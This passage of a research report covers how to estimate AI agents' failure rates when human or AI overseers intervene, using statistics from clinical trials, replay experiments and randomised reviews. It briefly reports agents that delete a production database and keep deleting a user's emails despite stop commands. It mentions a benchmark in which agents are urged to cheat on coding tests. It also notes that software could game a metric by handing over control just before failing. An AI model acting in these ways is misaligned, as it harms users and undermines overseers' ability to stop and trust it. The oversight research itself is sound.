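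Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This could mean that the agent needed less correction or that users were checking its work less. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which favors the first explanation. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so a task would have counted as a success if both Claude and the user missed an error in it.

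How often overseers catch failures also seems to depend on what they are asked to review. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users may also reject a plan simply because they wanted something else, so not every rejection prevents a failure. Still, users object to plans much more often than to single commands, so a company that replaced one kind of review with the other could change the share of failures its overseers catch without changing the AI or the staff. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, so users in those sessions get no prompts they could refuse.

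Passi and Singh describe an error that no check of the final result would have caught. Researchers at the laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

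A count of wrong answers would show no failure here, although the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with another set of flies. But reviewing the steps takes far more work than checking the answer. Passi and Singh cite a study of another system in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. An overseer with hundreds of such tasks a day would have to skip most of the messages. The biologists had time to look closely because their job was to evaluate agents, so ordinary users probably find fewer shortcuts.

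### Disagreement over when to step in

The share of failures that overseers catch could also change when one overseer replaces another. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three trained annotators read the 56-action record of an AI agent fixing a bug in astronomy software. Using the same written instructions, each marked the actions at which somebody should have told the agent to pause, reconsider its approach or clarify what it was confused about.

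The three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions. All three agreed on none of them, and two of the three agreed on only six. Two of the annotators marked no actions in common. Modgil measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.047 for where to intervene. One annotator had misread the task at first and marked 53 actions, so Modgil clarified the instructions and had that annotator start again.

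The agent went on to fix the bug. If that counts as finishing without failure, every takeover the annotators recommended would have been unnecessary in the sense used here, though some might have saved time. The experiment therefore shows that overseers can differ greatly in how often they step in, which directly affects the composite rate. They might still prevent the same number of failures, since two overseers who step in at different moments might both stop the same failure. The measure is also strict, because it counts annotators as disagreeing when they mark neighboring actions in the same bad stretch. The experiment had only three people read one run, so it can't show how much overseers disagree in general.

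*DelegationBench* (2026), a larger test, found better agreement. Three annotators judged 156 separate scenarios and chose whether the agent should act, ask, request or refuse. Alpha was 0.437 for the four responses and 0.543 for the simpler choice between acting and not acting. On that simpler choice, each pair of annotators agreed in 74% to 80% of scenarios. These annotators probably had an easier task than Modgil's, because they judged one proposed action at a time, like a clerk approving payments. Modgil's annotators had to pick the right moment in a long run, like a programmer watching an agent work for an hour.

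Even the better result is compatible with a large difference between overseers. One annotator would have let the agent act in 61 scenarios and another in 76.

### Takeovers that come too late or don't work

An overseer who notices every error may still fail to prevent the harm. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI systems, and an incident could fall under more than one. Three of these kinds correspond to the steps an overseer takes to prevent harm.

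| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | A consulting firm's report to the Australian government contained invented references, which an outside academic found after publication |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 60 | A coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds |
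| Someone tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, but this didn't restore human control | 42 | An agent went on deleting a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop |

In the last example, the user noticed the problem and tried to stop the agent from her phone but couldn't. By the time she reached her computer and shut it down, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. An experiment that measured only whether she noticed would have counted this as a success.

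The share of failures that overseers catch can fall even when the overseers themselves haven't changed, as the nine-second deletion shows. If a new version of an agent works ten times faster, the programmer watching it has a tenth of the time to react. Of the 60 incidents with no real chance to intervene, 54 involved systems acting largely on their own. Wang and colleagues do not infer from such counts how common each breakdown is in practice, because their sources cover only incidents that somebody made public.

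The 42 failed interventions make up 6% of the collection. This share isn't the failure rate of interventions, because most of the other incidents involved no recorded attempt to stop the system, and the collection, like the federal crash reports, leaves out interventions that prevented the harm.

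## What ordinary operating records can and cannot show about prevented failures

Unlike a collection of public incidents, a firm's own log includes the takeovers that prevented harm, but they look the same there as takeovers that prevented nothing. In the running example, the manager can see 300 takeovers, 5 of them followed by harm, and 10 failures in the 9,700 tasks that nobody interrupted.

Statisticians would call each takeover a competing event, because it stops anyone from seeing whether a failure would have followed. Preventive maintenance raises the same problem, since a mechanic who replaces a part early never learns when it would have broken. *On Testing Dependence between Time to Failure and Cause of Failure* mentions earlier work that tried to find the failure times engineers would have observed without preventive maintenance.

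The hypothetical rate has a part that the log shows and a part that it hides:

hypothetical rate = share of tasks that fail without a takeover + (share of tasks with a takeover × q)

Here q is the share of interrupted tasks in which the AI would have failed if nobody had stepped in. The log contains the first term (0.10%) and the share of tasks with a takeover (3%), but not q. In the example, q is 20% (60 of 300), so the rate is 0.70%.

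### Two firms with identical logs

Suppose two firms have logs identical to this one. At the first firm, the program would have finished all 300 interrupted tasks correctly, so q is 0 and the hypothetical rate is 0.10%. The clerk prevented no failures and caused all 5 of the harms that followed a takeover. At the second firm, the program would have failed in all 300, so q is 100% and the rate is 3.10%. The clerk there prevented 295 failures. Without a clerk, wrong payments would fall from 15 to 10 at the first firm and rise from 15 to 310 at the second.

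These two cases also set the limits of the hypothetical rate, which can't be lower than the share of tasks that failed without a takeover or higher than the composite rate. The limits differ by the share of tasks with a takeover, so we learn the least about the AI from a cautious overseer's log. The table compares the three clerks from earlier examples, who all supervised a program with a true rate of 0.70%.

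| Overseer | Takeovers | Failures without a takeover | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk in the running example | 300 | 10 | 0.10% | 3.10% |
| Anxious clerk | 1,000 | 2 | 0.02% | 10.02% |
| Clerk who steps in only when sure | 120 | 25 | 0.25% | 1.45% |

If all three clerks had supervised the same program on comparable payments, its failure rate would have to fall where the three ranges overlap, between 0.25% and 1.45%. A firm with only the anxious clerk's log would know that its program fails on between 0.02% and 10% of tasks.

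The limits assume that the AI and its surroundings would behave the same way in the uninterrupted tasks if no overseer were present. That could easily be wrong, because the AI may depend on the clerk's answers to its questions, and fraudsters may send more false invoices once they learn that nobody reads them. Some of the 9,700 payments that went through without a takeover might then fail too, and the failure rate could exceed the upper limit.

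For Waymo's 2019 cars, the limits are too wide to be of much use. The cars had about 3 contacts per million miles with no disengagement beforehand, and at least 4,700 disengagements per million miles. The records alone are therefore consistent with anything from 3 to more than 4,700 contacts per million miles without an operator. Nearly all the information in Waymo's estimate of 7.5 came from the simulations.

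### Why a longer log doesn't help

More data would make the 0.10% and the 3% more precise but leave q unknown. Recording the exact time of every takeover and failure doesn't solve the problem either, as Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*.

Tsiatis considered an animal exposed to several possible causes of death. For each cause, the animal has a potential survival time, the age at which it would die if no other cause existed. An observer sees only the shortest of these times and its cause. To work out how long animals would live if one cause disappeared, researchers usually assumed that these times were independent, so that an animal prone to one disease was no more or less prone to another.

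Tsiatis showed that some set of independent survival times will reproduce any records exactly, however complete the records are. Infinitely many sets of dependent survival times will reproduce the same records, and these can imply very different survival if one of the causes were removed. A model that assumes independence may therefore fit the data well, but this is not evidence of independence.

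For an AI agent on a long task, failure and takeover correspond to the two diseases. Independence would mean that when the overseer steps in is unrelated to how close the agent is to failing. The times of takeovers and failures can never disprove this assumption, even though it is plainly false for any overseer who is paying attention.

The error can be large. In Tsiatis's example, animals that would survive one disease longest tend to die early of the other. The formulas imply that 61% of the animals would reach age 5 (in arbitrary units) if only the first disease existed. The usual calculation gives 17%, or 47% when the link between the diseases is weaker. Both estimates are too low, but with overseers the error usually goes the other way. Overseers tend to take over when failure is near, so the calculation leaves out the moments when the agent is most likely to fail and makes it look more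 reliable than it is.

*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which recorded information about each task can overcome Tsiatis's result, for two standard families of statistical model. The analyst then has to assume that the model's form is correct instead of assuming independence.

### Medical risk models that prompt treatment

Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem. A risk model estimates a patient's chance of illness or death, and doctors often treat the patients with the highest estimated risk. Suppose a hospital's model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of a serious infection. Doctors treat all of them early, and only 5 fall ill. Judged by the hospital's records, the model appears to overstate the risk sixfold, although it may have been exactly right about what would have happened without treatment. Similarly, when a human takes over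 from an AI, the records don't show any errors the AI would have made without the takeover.

This problem has several names. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, call it "treatment drop-in" when patients start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome. The full title of *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) includes the phrase "confounding medical interventions".

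In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) apply four of the ICH strategies to risk models. They used records of 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old starting hemodialysis, the strategies give these ten-year figures:

| Chance of | Strategy | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dying, if nobody received transplants | Hypothetical | 59–62% |
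| Dying, with transplants as available in those years | Treatment policy | 43% |
| Dying before getting a transplant | While on treatment | 34% |
| Dying or getting a transplant | Composite | 95% |

A patient who heard only one of these numbers could badly misjudge their outlook. Van Geloven and colleagues argue that only the hypothetical figure can inform the decision whether to treat, because the other three are already based on an assumed pattern of treatment.

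QRISK3 calculates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Its developers used data on people who weren't taking statins at the start, but ignored any statins they took later. Since statins reduce the risk, the calculated figure is lower than the risk without treatment. A doctor who mistakes the calculated figure for the untreated risk may fail to treat a patient who needs statins. A manager makes the same mistake by reading 0.15% as the program's own error rate.

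The hypothetical estimate of 59–62% comes from four methods that all relied on a few recorded facts. Two used only age and type of dialysis, and the other two added other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium. If doctors favored fitter patients for transplants in ways these records don't capture, all four methods probably overstate the risk without a transplant. By Tsiatis's argument, the close agreement between the methods can't rule this out.

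### Leaving out the interrupted tasks

As a shortcut, evaluators often drop every task in which a human took over. In the running example, this gives a failure rate of about 0.10% (10 in 9,700) instead of 0.70%. Evaluators who do this are assuming that the AI would have failed no more often in interrupted tasks than in uninterrupted ones. At that rate, it would have failed in 0.3 of the 300 interrupted tasks on average, but in the example it would have failed in 60.

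Another version keeps each run up to the takeover and treats everything afterwards as unobserved, which statisticians call censoring. Censoring is harmless when the reason a record stops has nothing to do with the outcome. EMA's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) distinguishes a cancer patient who switches treatments from one whose record stops because the trial has ended. The switch is an intercurrent event, while the end of the trial is "administrative censoring". Closing a firm's monthly log while an agent is still working is like ending the trial, but an overseer stopping the agent is like the treatment switch.

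Fang and Jin (2025), in *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, sort censoring into three types, borrowed from the theory of missing data. Applied to the payments program, they look like this:

- Completely at random: a fire alarm sends everyone home, and the clerk stops whatever the program is doing.
- At random: the clerk stops payments to new bank accounts regardless of whether they look wrong, and the log records which accounts are new.
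- Not at random: the clerk stops a payment because something about the invoice looks odd, and nobody records what it was.

An analyst can safely ignore the takeovers only in the fire-alarm case. The log contains enough information to correct for takeovers prompted by new bank accounts, but not for those prompted by the clerk's unrecorded suspicions. Most real overseers probably act on both recorded and unrecorded reasons, so censoring at takeover will usually be informative, meaning that whether a takeover occurs is related to whether the task would have failed. Deng, Han and Zhou (2024), in *Inference for Cumulative Incidences and Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials*, make the same objection to treating intercurrent events in drug trials as uninformative censoring.

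Medical researchers often use the shortcut without saying what it assumes. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review that found 16 models for predicting death among dialysis patients. For five models, the developers censored patients at transplantation without explaining what that meant for the result. For three they excluded patients with transplants, for three they counted deaths after transplantation, and for five they didn't say what they had done.

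In a simulation the true answer is known, so researchers can measure the error in an estimate. In *Dealing with multiple intercurrent events using hypothetical and treatment policy strategies simultaneously*, Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett (2025) simulated trials in which some patients received rescue medication and some stopped their assigned treatment. They tried three versions of how these two events influence each other, running 10,000 trials of 2,000 patients for each. Dropping the patients who had rescue medication biased the estimate of the drug's effect in all three.

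### Counting only harm under the AI's control

The while-on-treatment strategy also leaves out whatever happens after a takeover, but it doesn't estimate what would happen without takeovers. For an AI, it gives the share of all tasks in which harm occurs while the AI is still in control. In the running example, that is 10 in 10,000, or 0.10%. The 300 interrupted tasks, including the 5 that ended in harm, stay in the denominator and count as tasks without a failure.

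Hernán and colleagues reject this strategy, arguing that it describes what to do with data rather than a quantity to estimate. That objection is strong for a measurement like blood sugar, where each patient's last reading before rescue comes at a different time. It is weaker for yes-or-no harm, because "the share of tasks in which the AI does harm before anyone takes over" is a definite quantity, which both Deng and colleagues and van Geloven and colleagues write as a probability. This quantity can also be useful, just as someone waiting for a liver transplant has good reason to ask about the chance of dying on the waiting list.

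Comparisons are a more serious problem. Deng and colleagues warn that the result is hard to interpret when the two groups differ in how often the intercurrent event occurs. The same program has a while-on-treatment rate of 0.02% under the anxious clerk, so it looks five times better than under the ordinary clerk. A developer could also improve the figure by having the software hand over control just before it would fail. The strategy also does not count harm that appears only after a takeover, as in Fleming and colleagues' example of the frail patients.

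### Counting only tasks that neither system would have interrupted

The principal stratum strategy compares two versions of the payments program using only the payments that the clerk would let through whichever version had prepared them. Its advantage is that both versions are judged on the same kind of payment, and no takeover affects the outcomes.

The log doesn't show which payments the clerk would leave alone under both versions of the AI. Normally only one version prepares each payment, so nobody sees whether the clerk would have stopped the other version's attempt. Suppose the clerk would take over 300 of 10,000 payments with the old version and 360 with the new one. The 300 could all be among the 360, or the two sets could have no payments in common. The number the clerk would leave alone under both versions could therefore be anywhere from 9,340 to 9,640.

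Researchers fill the gap with assumptions. One is monotonicity, which here would mean that any payment the clerk stops when the old version prepares it would also be stopped if the new version prepared it. Stensrud and Dukes (2021), in *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events*, say that principal stratum effects need assumptions that nobody can test "even in principle", because they concern what the same patient would do under each of two treatments. *Chasing Shadows* (2024) examines the recent trial literature and finds that some popular assumptions are "not only implausible but often inevitably violated".

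Supporters of the strategy accept much of this criticism. *Principal Stratum Strategy* (2020) argues that it suits some real questions, such as a vaccine's effect on people who become infected anyway, but concedes that its assumptions are "quite strong and usually unverifiable". The paper suggests that cross-over trials, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, may allow weaker assumptions. *Outcomes truncated by death in RCTs* (2023) describes a cross-over trial by Qu and colleagues in which monotonicity did not hold well for two of the variables examined, although some other common assumptions seemed reasonable. Such a trial can test these assumptions only if the first treatment has worn off before the second begins.

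Software makes a cross-over easy, since both versions can prepare the same invoice. But a clerk who has just seen one attempt will judge the other differently, so the firm would need two clerks, and overseers often disagree about when to step in. The most important objection for safety applies even to a perfect cross-over: the strategy removes every payment on which either version gave the clerk cause to intervene. In the example, the old version would fail in at most 0.11% of the remaining payments and the new one in at most 0.21%, while their hypothetical rates over all payments are 0.70% and 1.40%. Hernán and colleagues also object, as Fleming and colleagues do, that nobody can identify the group in advance.

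### Giving more weight to tasks that resemble the interrupted ones

Inverse probability weighting estimates q from uninterrupted tasks that resemble the interrupted ones. An analyst uses recorded features to estimate each task's probability of finishing without a takeover. Each uninterrupted task then counts as 1 divided by that probability, so a task with a one-in-five chance of finishing without a takeover counts as five tasks.

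Suppose the clerk stops payments to new bank accounts as a matter of routine, but 30 of them went through during lunch breaks.

| | To new accounts | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 255 | 9,745 |
| Takeovers | 225 | 75 |
| Payments without a takeover | 30 | 9,670 |
| Failures among those | 8 | 2 |
| Weight of each | 255 ÷ 30 = 8.5 | 9,745 ÷ 9,670 = 1.01 |
| Weighted failures | 68 | 2 |

The weighted total is 70 failures in 10,000 tasks, or 0.70%, which matches the true rate. The method works here because lunch breaks are unrelated to whether a payment is wrong, so the 30 payments are a fair sample of the 255. But the result depends heavily on 8 failures in those 30 payments, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 1.1%.

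If the clerk had instead looked at all 255 and let through the 30 that seemed safest, the other 225 would have failed at a higher rate than 8 in 30. The estimate would be too low, but the table would look the same. Weighting therefore requires the log to record everything that influenced both the takeover and the outcome, and only the clerk can say whether it does.

Weighting also requires positivity, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of going uninterrupted, so it fails where overseers always step in. It is almost as unreliable where they nearly always do. If they left only one of the 255 payments uninterrupted, that payment would have a weight of 255, and the estimated failure rate would be 2.57% if it failed and 0.02% if it didn't. In *Prediction Under Interventions*, Keogh and Van Geloven (2024) therefore advise researchers to study only treatment strategies that a sufficiently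 large group of patients followed.

Long tasks are harder to analyze because an overseer can step in at many points. Olarte Parra and colleagues estimate the probability that a patient goes without rescue medication at each visit, using what doctors knew by then, and multiply the probabilities together. For an AI agent, the records would have to include error messages and other signs of trouble during the run. The weights can also grow quickly. An agent with a 10% chance of a takeover at each of ten checkpoints has a 35% chance of finishing without one, so each run that does counts as nearly three. In the simulations, weighting removed the bias when the statistical model correctly represented how rescue medication and stopping treatment affected each other. In two of the three set-ups, a model that got this wrong left some bias.

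Imperfect weighting may still be better than none. Keogh and Van Geloven checked a risk model's predictions using weighting, then using only the patients who happened to follow the treatment strategy being studied. They deliberately violated one of weighting's assumptions at a time. In one set of simulations, weighting had the smaller bias in 58 of 64 comparisons. The size of the advantage depends on how badly the assumptions fail, so this count can't be applied directly to a log that omits the overseer's main reasons.

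They also applied the method to 43,190 people on the US liver transplant waiting list. Their models predicted that over three years 54.1% would die or become too ill to stay on the list without a transplant, compared with 11.7% with one. After weighting, outcomes were within 2% of the prediction without a transplant and within 6% with one. The close match is encouraging, but the weighted outcomes are themselves estimates, and they too would be wrong if doctors had acted on information missing from the registry.

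For AI systems, weighting is most promising where human takeovers follow written rules or depend on staffing, because a log can record both. It is least promising where a safety driver takes over in reaction to something in the road. Some firms may do better by leaving a random share of low-risk tasks uninterrupted, which creates the comparison group that the ordinary log lacks.

### Asking experts to review a sample

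A firm can also estimate q by having experts review a random sample of takeovers and judge whether the AI would have failed in each one. Suppose they review 100 of the 300 takeovers and conclude that the AI would have failed in 20. At that rate, it would have failed in 60 of the 300. Adding the 10 failures that occurred without a takeover gives 70, or a failure rate of 0.70%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.50% to 0.97%, before allowing for reviewers' mistakes. This interval is less than a sixth as wide as the range of 0.10% to 3.10% from the log alone.

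The sample has to be random, because if the clerk picks the 100 most memorable takeovers, the share of real errors among them will probably be far above 20%. The reviewers should ask whether the AI would have failed alone, not whether the takeover helped, because the hypothetical rate includes the 4 tasks in which the clerk stepped in and harm followed anyway.

Reviewers' mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the tasks in which the AI would have failed, but wrongly judge that it would have failed in 10% of the others. Of the 100 takeovers, they would flag 18 of the 20 real errors and 8 of the 80 harmless cases, and this total of 26 raises the estimated failure rate to 0.88%. The 8 false alarms outnumber the 2 missed errors because most takeovers were unnecessary. The more often an overseer takes over unnecessarily, the more a review will tend to exaggerate the AI's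 failures.

The firm can correct for this if it knows how often its reviewers are wrong. It could mix in payments from a test account, where the program finished without interference and the outcome is known, and hide the ending from the reviewers. The correction is then:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (26% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%), which gives back the 20%. The test payments have to be about as hard to judge as the real takeovers, or the measured error rates won't apply. Hiding the clerk's notes would also help, since a reviewer who reads "caught a wrong account number" is likely to agree.

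A simple random sample works poorly when few takeovers prevent a failure. In Waymo's simulations, fewer than 1 in 1,000 disengagements were followed by a contact, so a random sample of 100 would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Even if reviewers found none, the true share could plausibly be as high as about 3%, or more than 140 contacts per million miles. It would be more efficient for experts to review most of the disengagements that happened close to other road users and a small fraction of the rest, then weight each group's results according to the fraction they reviewed.

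Expert judgment is likely to be least reliable for agents on long tasks. A reviewer can check a payment against its invoice, but when a programmer stops an agent after a bad edit, it is harder to judge what would have happened next. The agent might have run its tests, found the mistake and fixed it two steps later, or it might have spent another hour building on it.

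## What replaying runs and randomising interventions can show

When a programmer stops an agent after a bad edit, a developer can sometimes find out by experiment what would have happened next. If the work took place entirely on a computer, the developer can restore everything to its state just before the takeover and let the agent continue. If some of it can't be restored, the developer can decide at random, during the work, whether someone steps in. Any differences between the interrupted and uninterrupted steps before anyone steps in are then due to chance.

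### Restoring a run and changing one action

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used replay to test whether AI models can find and fix the mistake in another agent's failed run. The agents worked in a simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders, corrected stock records and emailed customers. A program compared the final records with the correct ones, to the cent, so nobody had to judge whether a task had succeeded.

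The test of each failed run had four steps:

1. A model read the whole run, knowing that it had failed, and proposed one replacement action at one point.
2. The software restored the shop to its exact state before that point, by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result matched the original.
3. It carried out the replacement action and let the original agent finish alone, five times over.
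4. It restored the same state and let the agent finish five more times after its own original action.

The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action. Canale and Soulis call the runs with the original action a placebo because those runs show how often the agent recovers without help.

In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven of the 13 models rewrote the email in a way that worked all five times. The agent's own email worked once in five, so those models scored 80 points. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five times. With its original refund, the agent succeeded three times out of five, so that model scored −60.

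Across 62 failed runs, corrections from the best of the 13 models (Grok 4.7) raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). No difference between models was significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. In five of the runs, no model's correction ever worked.

Those 62 runs aren't typical failures. The agents' first attempts produced 124 clean failures, and Canale and Soulis kept a run only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task. They then replayed the agent's own action five times from just before its first irreversible step, and dropped the run if it succeeded more than once. Half remained, and their average success rate was only 3.5% because the researchers had chosen runs that nearly always fail. Even in these runs, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time when restarted from a random point, probably because many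 such points come early, when the agent can still read a document it skipped the first time.

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis also had models supervise runs live. A supervisor saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run, without knowing how the run would end. Canale and Soulis mixed the 62 failing runs with 25 that were going to succeed. Four models did both jobs on the same failing runs, and the table gives the percentage-point rise in success rate that each achieved.

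| Model | After the failure | Live | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to 6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to 7) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 3.2 (−8 to 14) |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly worse live, so the gap may be specific to that model. It identified failing runs accurately, stepping in on all 62 of them and on only 3 of the 25 good ones. But 81% of its live interventions made the agent look something up, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent then made the next decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

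The supervisor would have received a perfect score if an evaluator had counted only whether it stepped in on failing runs. For the same reason, a firm shouldn't assume that the reviewer who best explains last month's errors will prevent the most errors next month.

### "Would have failed" is a probability

The placebo matters because an agent that fails a task once may succeed on another try, or succeed once and then fail. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs by teams of agents and ran each task three more times with the same settings. Of the 162 new attempts, 85 failed, even though the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. Live websites can return different results from one hour to the next, and a small difference early in a run can change the rest of it.

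A developer who restores a run, applies the clerk's correction and sees the task succeed may record a rescue when the task would have succeeded anyway. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, returned failed runs to an earlier step and repaired 45% of them, but 16% also recovered in a control group that just tried again. In *AgentTether* (2026), a repair system fixed 69% of failed runs and blind retrying fixed 43%. Luan and colleagues found that only 6.9% recovered within three blind retries. Because recovery rates from retrying alone vary so widely, developers have to measure the rate on their own systems.

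In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) define this chance precisely. For a run with history h, the prefix value V(h) is the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues with its remaining budget of steps. They estimate it by restarting the agent many times from the same point and counting successes. For many tasks the value is close to 0 or 1. One of their agents attempted 150 programming tasks eight times each, and it always succeeded on 77 and always failed on 28. On the other 45, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, partly by chance.

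The running example has so far treated 60 of the clerk's 300 takeovers as tasks that the program would definitely have failed. With replay, each takeover instead gets a failure probability f, which is 1 − V at the moment the clerk stepped in. The sum of these probabilities takes the place of the 60:

hypothetical rate = (failures without a takeover + sum of f over all takeovers) ÷ number of tasks

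Suppose the replays show three kinds of takeover.

| Takeovers | Chance of failure if the program continues | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 36 |
| 60 | 30% | 18 |
| 200 | 3% | 6 |
| Total: 300 | 20% on average | 60 |

Adding the 10 failures that nobody interrupted gives 70, or 0.70%. This calculation doesn't require identifying which 60 takeovers prevented a failure, a question that has no definite answer for the 60 cases in the middle row.

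This calculation uses only the runs that Canale and Soulis call the placebo, in which the agent's own action goes ahead. The corrected runs are used to show how much good a takeover does.

Estimating a failure rate takes only a few replays per takeover, because the errors in individual takeovers largely average out. Shen and colleagues needed 331 restarts per run on average because they wanted to find the exact step where each task was lost. With one replay per takeover, the estimate for these 10,000 tasks would usually fall between about 0.61% and 0.79%, and with five replays between 0.66% and 0.74%. From the log alone, the rate could be anywhere between 0.10% and 3.10%.

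Researchers can also use replay to check the expert reviewers who might otherwise judge the takeovers. Shen and colleagues had a person with a software background read 40 runs without knowing how they ended. The reader found a mistake in 23 of 30 failed runs, a detection rate of 77%, and in 1 of 10 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Both rates are needed to correct a review, but the false-alarm rate is very rough because it is based on only ten runs. The reader was worse at identifying where things went wrong. The researchers tested ten of the marked steps and found that the agent's chance of success did not fall at five of them.

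### Flipping a coin at each step

Randomising interventions doesn't require restoring a run to an earlier state. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni and four colleagues at Stanford University used this method on a customer-service agent that handles orders for simulated shoppers in a benchmark called τ-bench Retail. Each time the agent proposed to use a tool, for example to cancel an order, the software decided at random, with equal odds, whether a second AI model would review the proposal. The reviewer could approve the proposal, replace it or ask the customer a question. Proposals that weren't reviewed went ahead unchanged.

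Because a coin flip decides which cancellations are reviewed, the reviewed and unreviewed ones are equally risky on average, so a difference in outcomes comes from the review or from chance.

The effect of a review also depends on whether anybody reviews the agent's later steps. Sawarni and colleagues therefore define three estimands. Let Y be 1 if the task succeeds (in this report's earlier notation, 1 meant harm), and let h be everything that has happened so far. A policy π is a rule for when to intervene. The basic quantity, which they call a blip, is the effect of intervening now when π governs every later step:

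b(h; π) = average of Y if someone intervenes now − average of Y if nobody does, given h

The estimands apply this to a group of steps G, such as all proposed cancellations:

- The blip with randomised continuation, τ(G; g), is the average of b(h; g) over the steps in G, where g is the coin-flip rule. It gives the effect of one review when coin flips decide on later reviews.
- The blip with no-treatment continuation, τ(G; 0), is the same average when nobody intervenes at any later step.
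- The policy gain, Δ(G) = V(π_G) − V(π₀), compares whole runs. V(π) is the average of Y under a policy, π_G intervenes at every step in G and nowhere else, and π₀ never intervenes.

The policy π₀ corresponds to the hypothetical strategy, since 1 − V(π₀) is the failure rate when nobody steps in. If π is the firm's actual rule for stepping in, 1 − V(π) is the treatment-policy rate. In the running example, V(π₀) is 99.30% and V(π) is 99.85%, so the clerk's work raises the success rate by 0.55 percentage points.

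V(π₀) is hard to measure directly when coin flips decide the reviews, because a run with ten eligible steps has about one chance in 1,000 of getting through without one. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate how much each review changed the outcome and subtract those effects from the outcomes of the reviewed runs. This depends on a statistical model of the effects, which could be wrong. The blip with randomised continuation doesn't depend on that model, because it is defined with later reviews decided by coin flips, as they were in the data.

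A test of the model on τ-bench Retail used 2,280 randomised runs to estimate the gain from each of nine policies, such as reviewing every request for order details. It then tried each policy directly in 456 new runs. Both methods gave positive estimates for all nine, their 95% intervals overlapped every time, and the direct estimate fell inside the model's interval for eight. This is good evidence for the model on this benchmark, where the runs were short enough to check its estimates directly.

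Their other two benchmarks show how much the effect depends on the step:

| Benchmark and intervention | Where it happened | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox: review of tool use on a simulated phone | All time and calculation tools | +1.8 score points (−0.2 to 3.8) |
| | Building a timestamp from a date | +6.9 score points (1.2 to 12.6) |
| ImpossibleBench: a note urging the agent to cheat on a coding test | After the first failed attempt | +3.3 points of rule-breaking (0.6 to 6.1) |
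| | After the fifth failed attempt | +9.4 points of rule-breaking (2.9 to 15.9) |

The timestamp result needs a fresh test because it is one of 49 groups, and with 95% intervals two or three groups would seem to show an effect by chance alone. The intervention in ImpossibleBench is an attack, so it provides no evidence about rescues, but it shows that the same random assignment can measure harm that an intervention causes.

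### When stepping in does more harm than good

An intervention can repair a run that was going to fail, or spoil one that was going to succeed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, turn this into a simple test. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention repairs, and d the share of good runs that it spoils. Then:

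change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention helps when this is above zero. Rearranging gives p × (r + d) > d, so the failure rate has to exceed a threshold:

p* = d ÷ (r + d)

If intervention repairs 40% of failing runs and spoils 10% of good ones, the two effects balance at a failure rate p* of 0.1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 20%. For an agent that fails in 20 of 100 tasks, intervention repairs 8 runs and spoils 8. For an agent that fails in 10 of 100, it repairs 4 and spoils 9, because there are fewer failing runs to repair and more good ones to spoil.

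The payments clerk easily passes this test. The clerk repairs 56 of 70 failures and spoils 1 of 9,930 good payments, so p* is about 0.013%, or roughly one failure in 8,000 payments. The clerk would do more harm than good only if the program failed less often than that, and the program's failure rate is 0.70%. A firm needs the hypothetical rate to make this comparison, because p is the failure rate without anyone stepping in.

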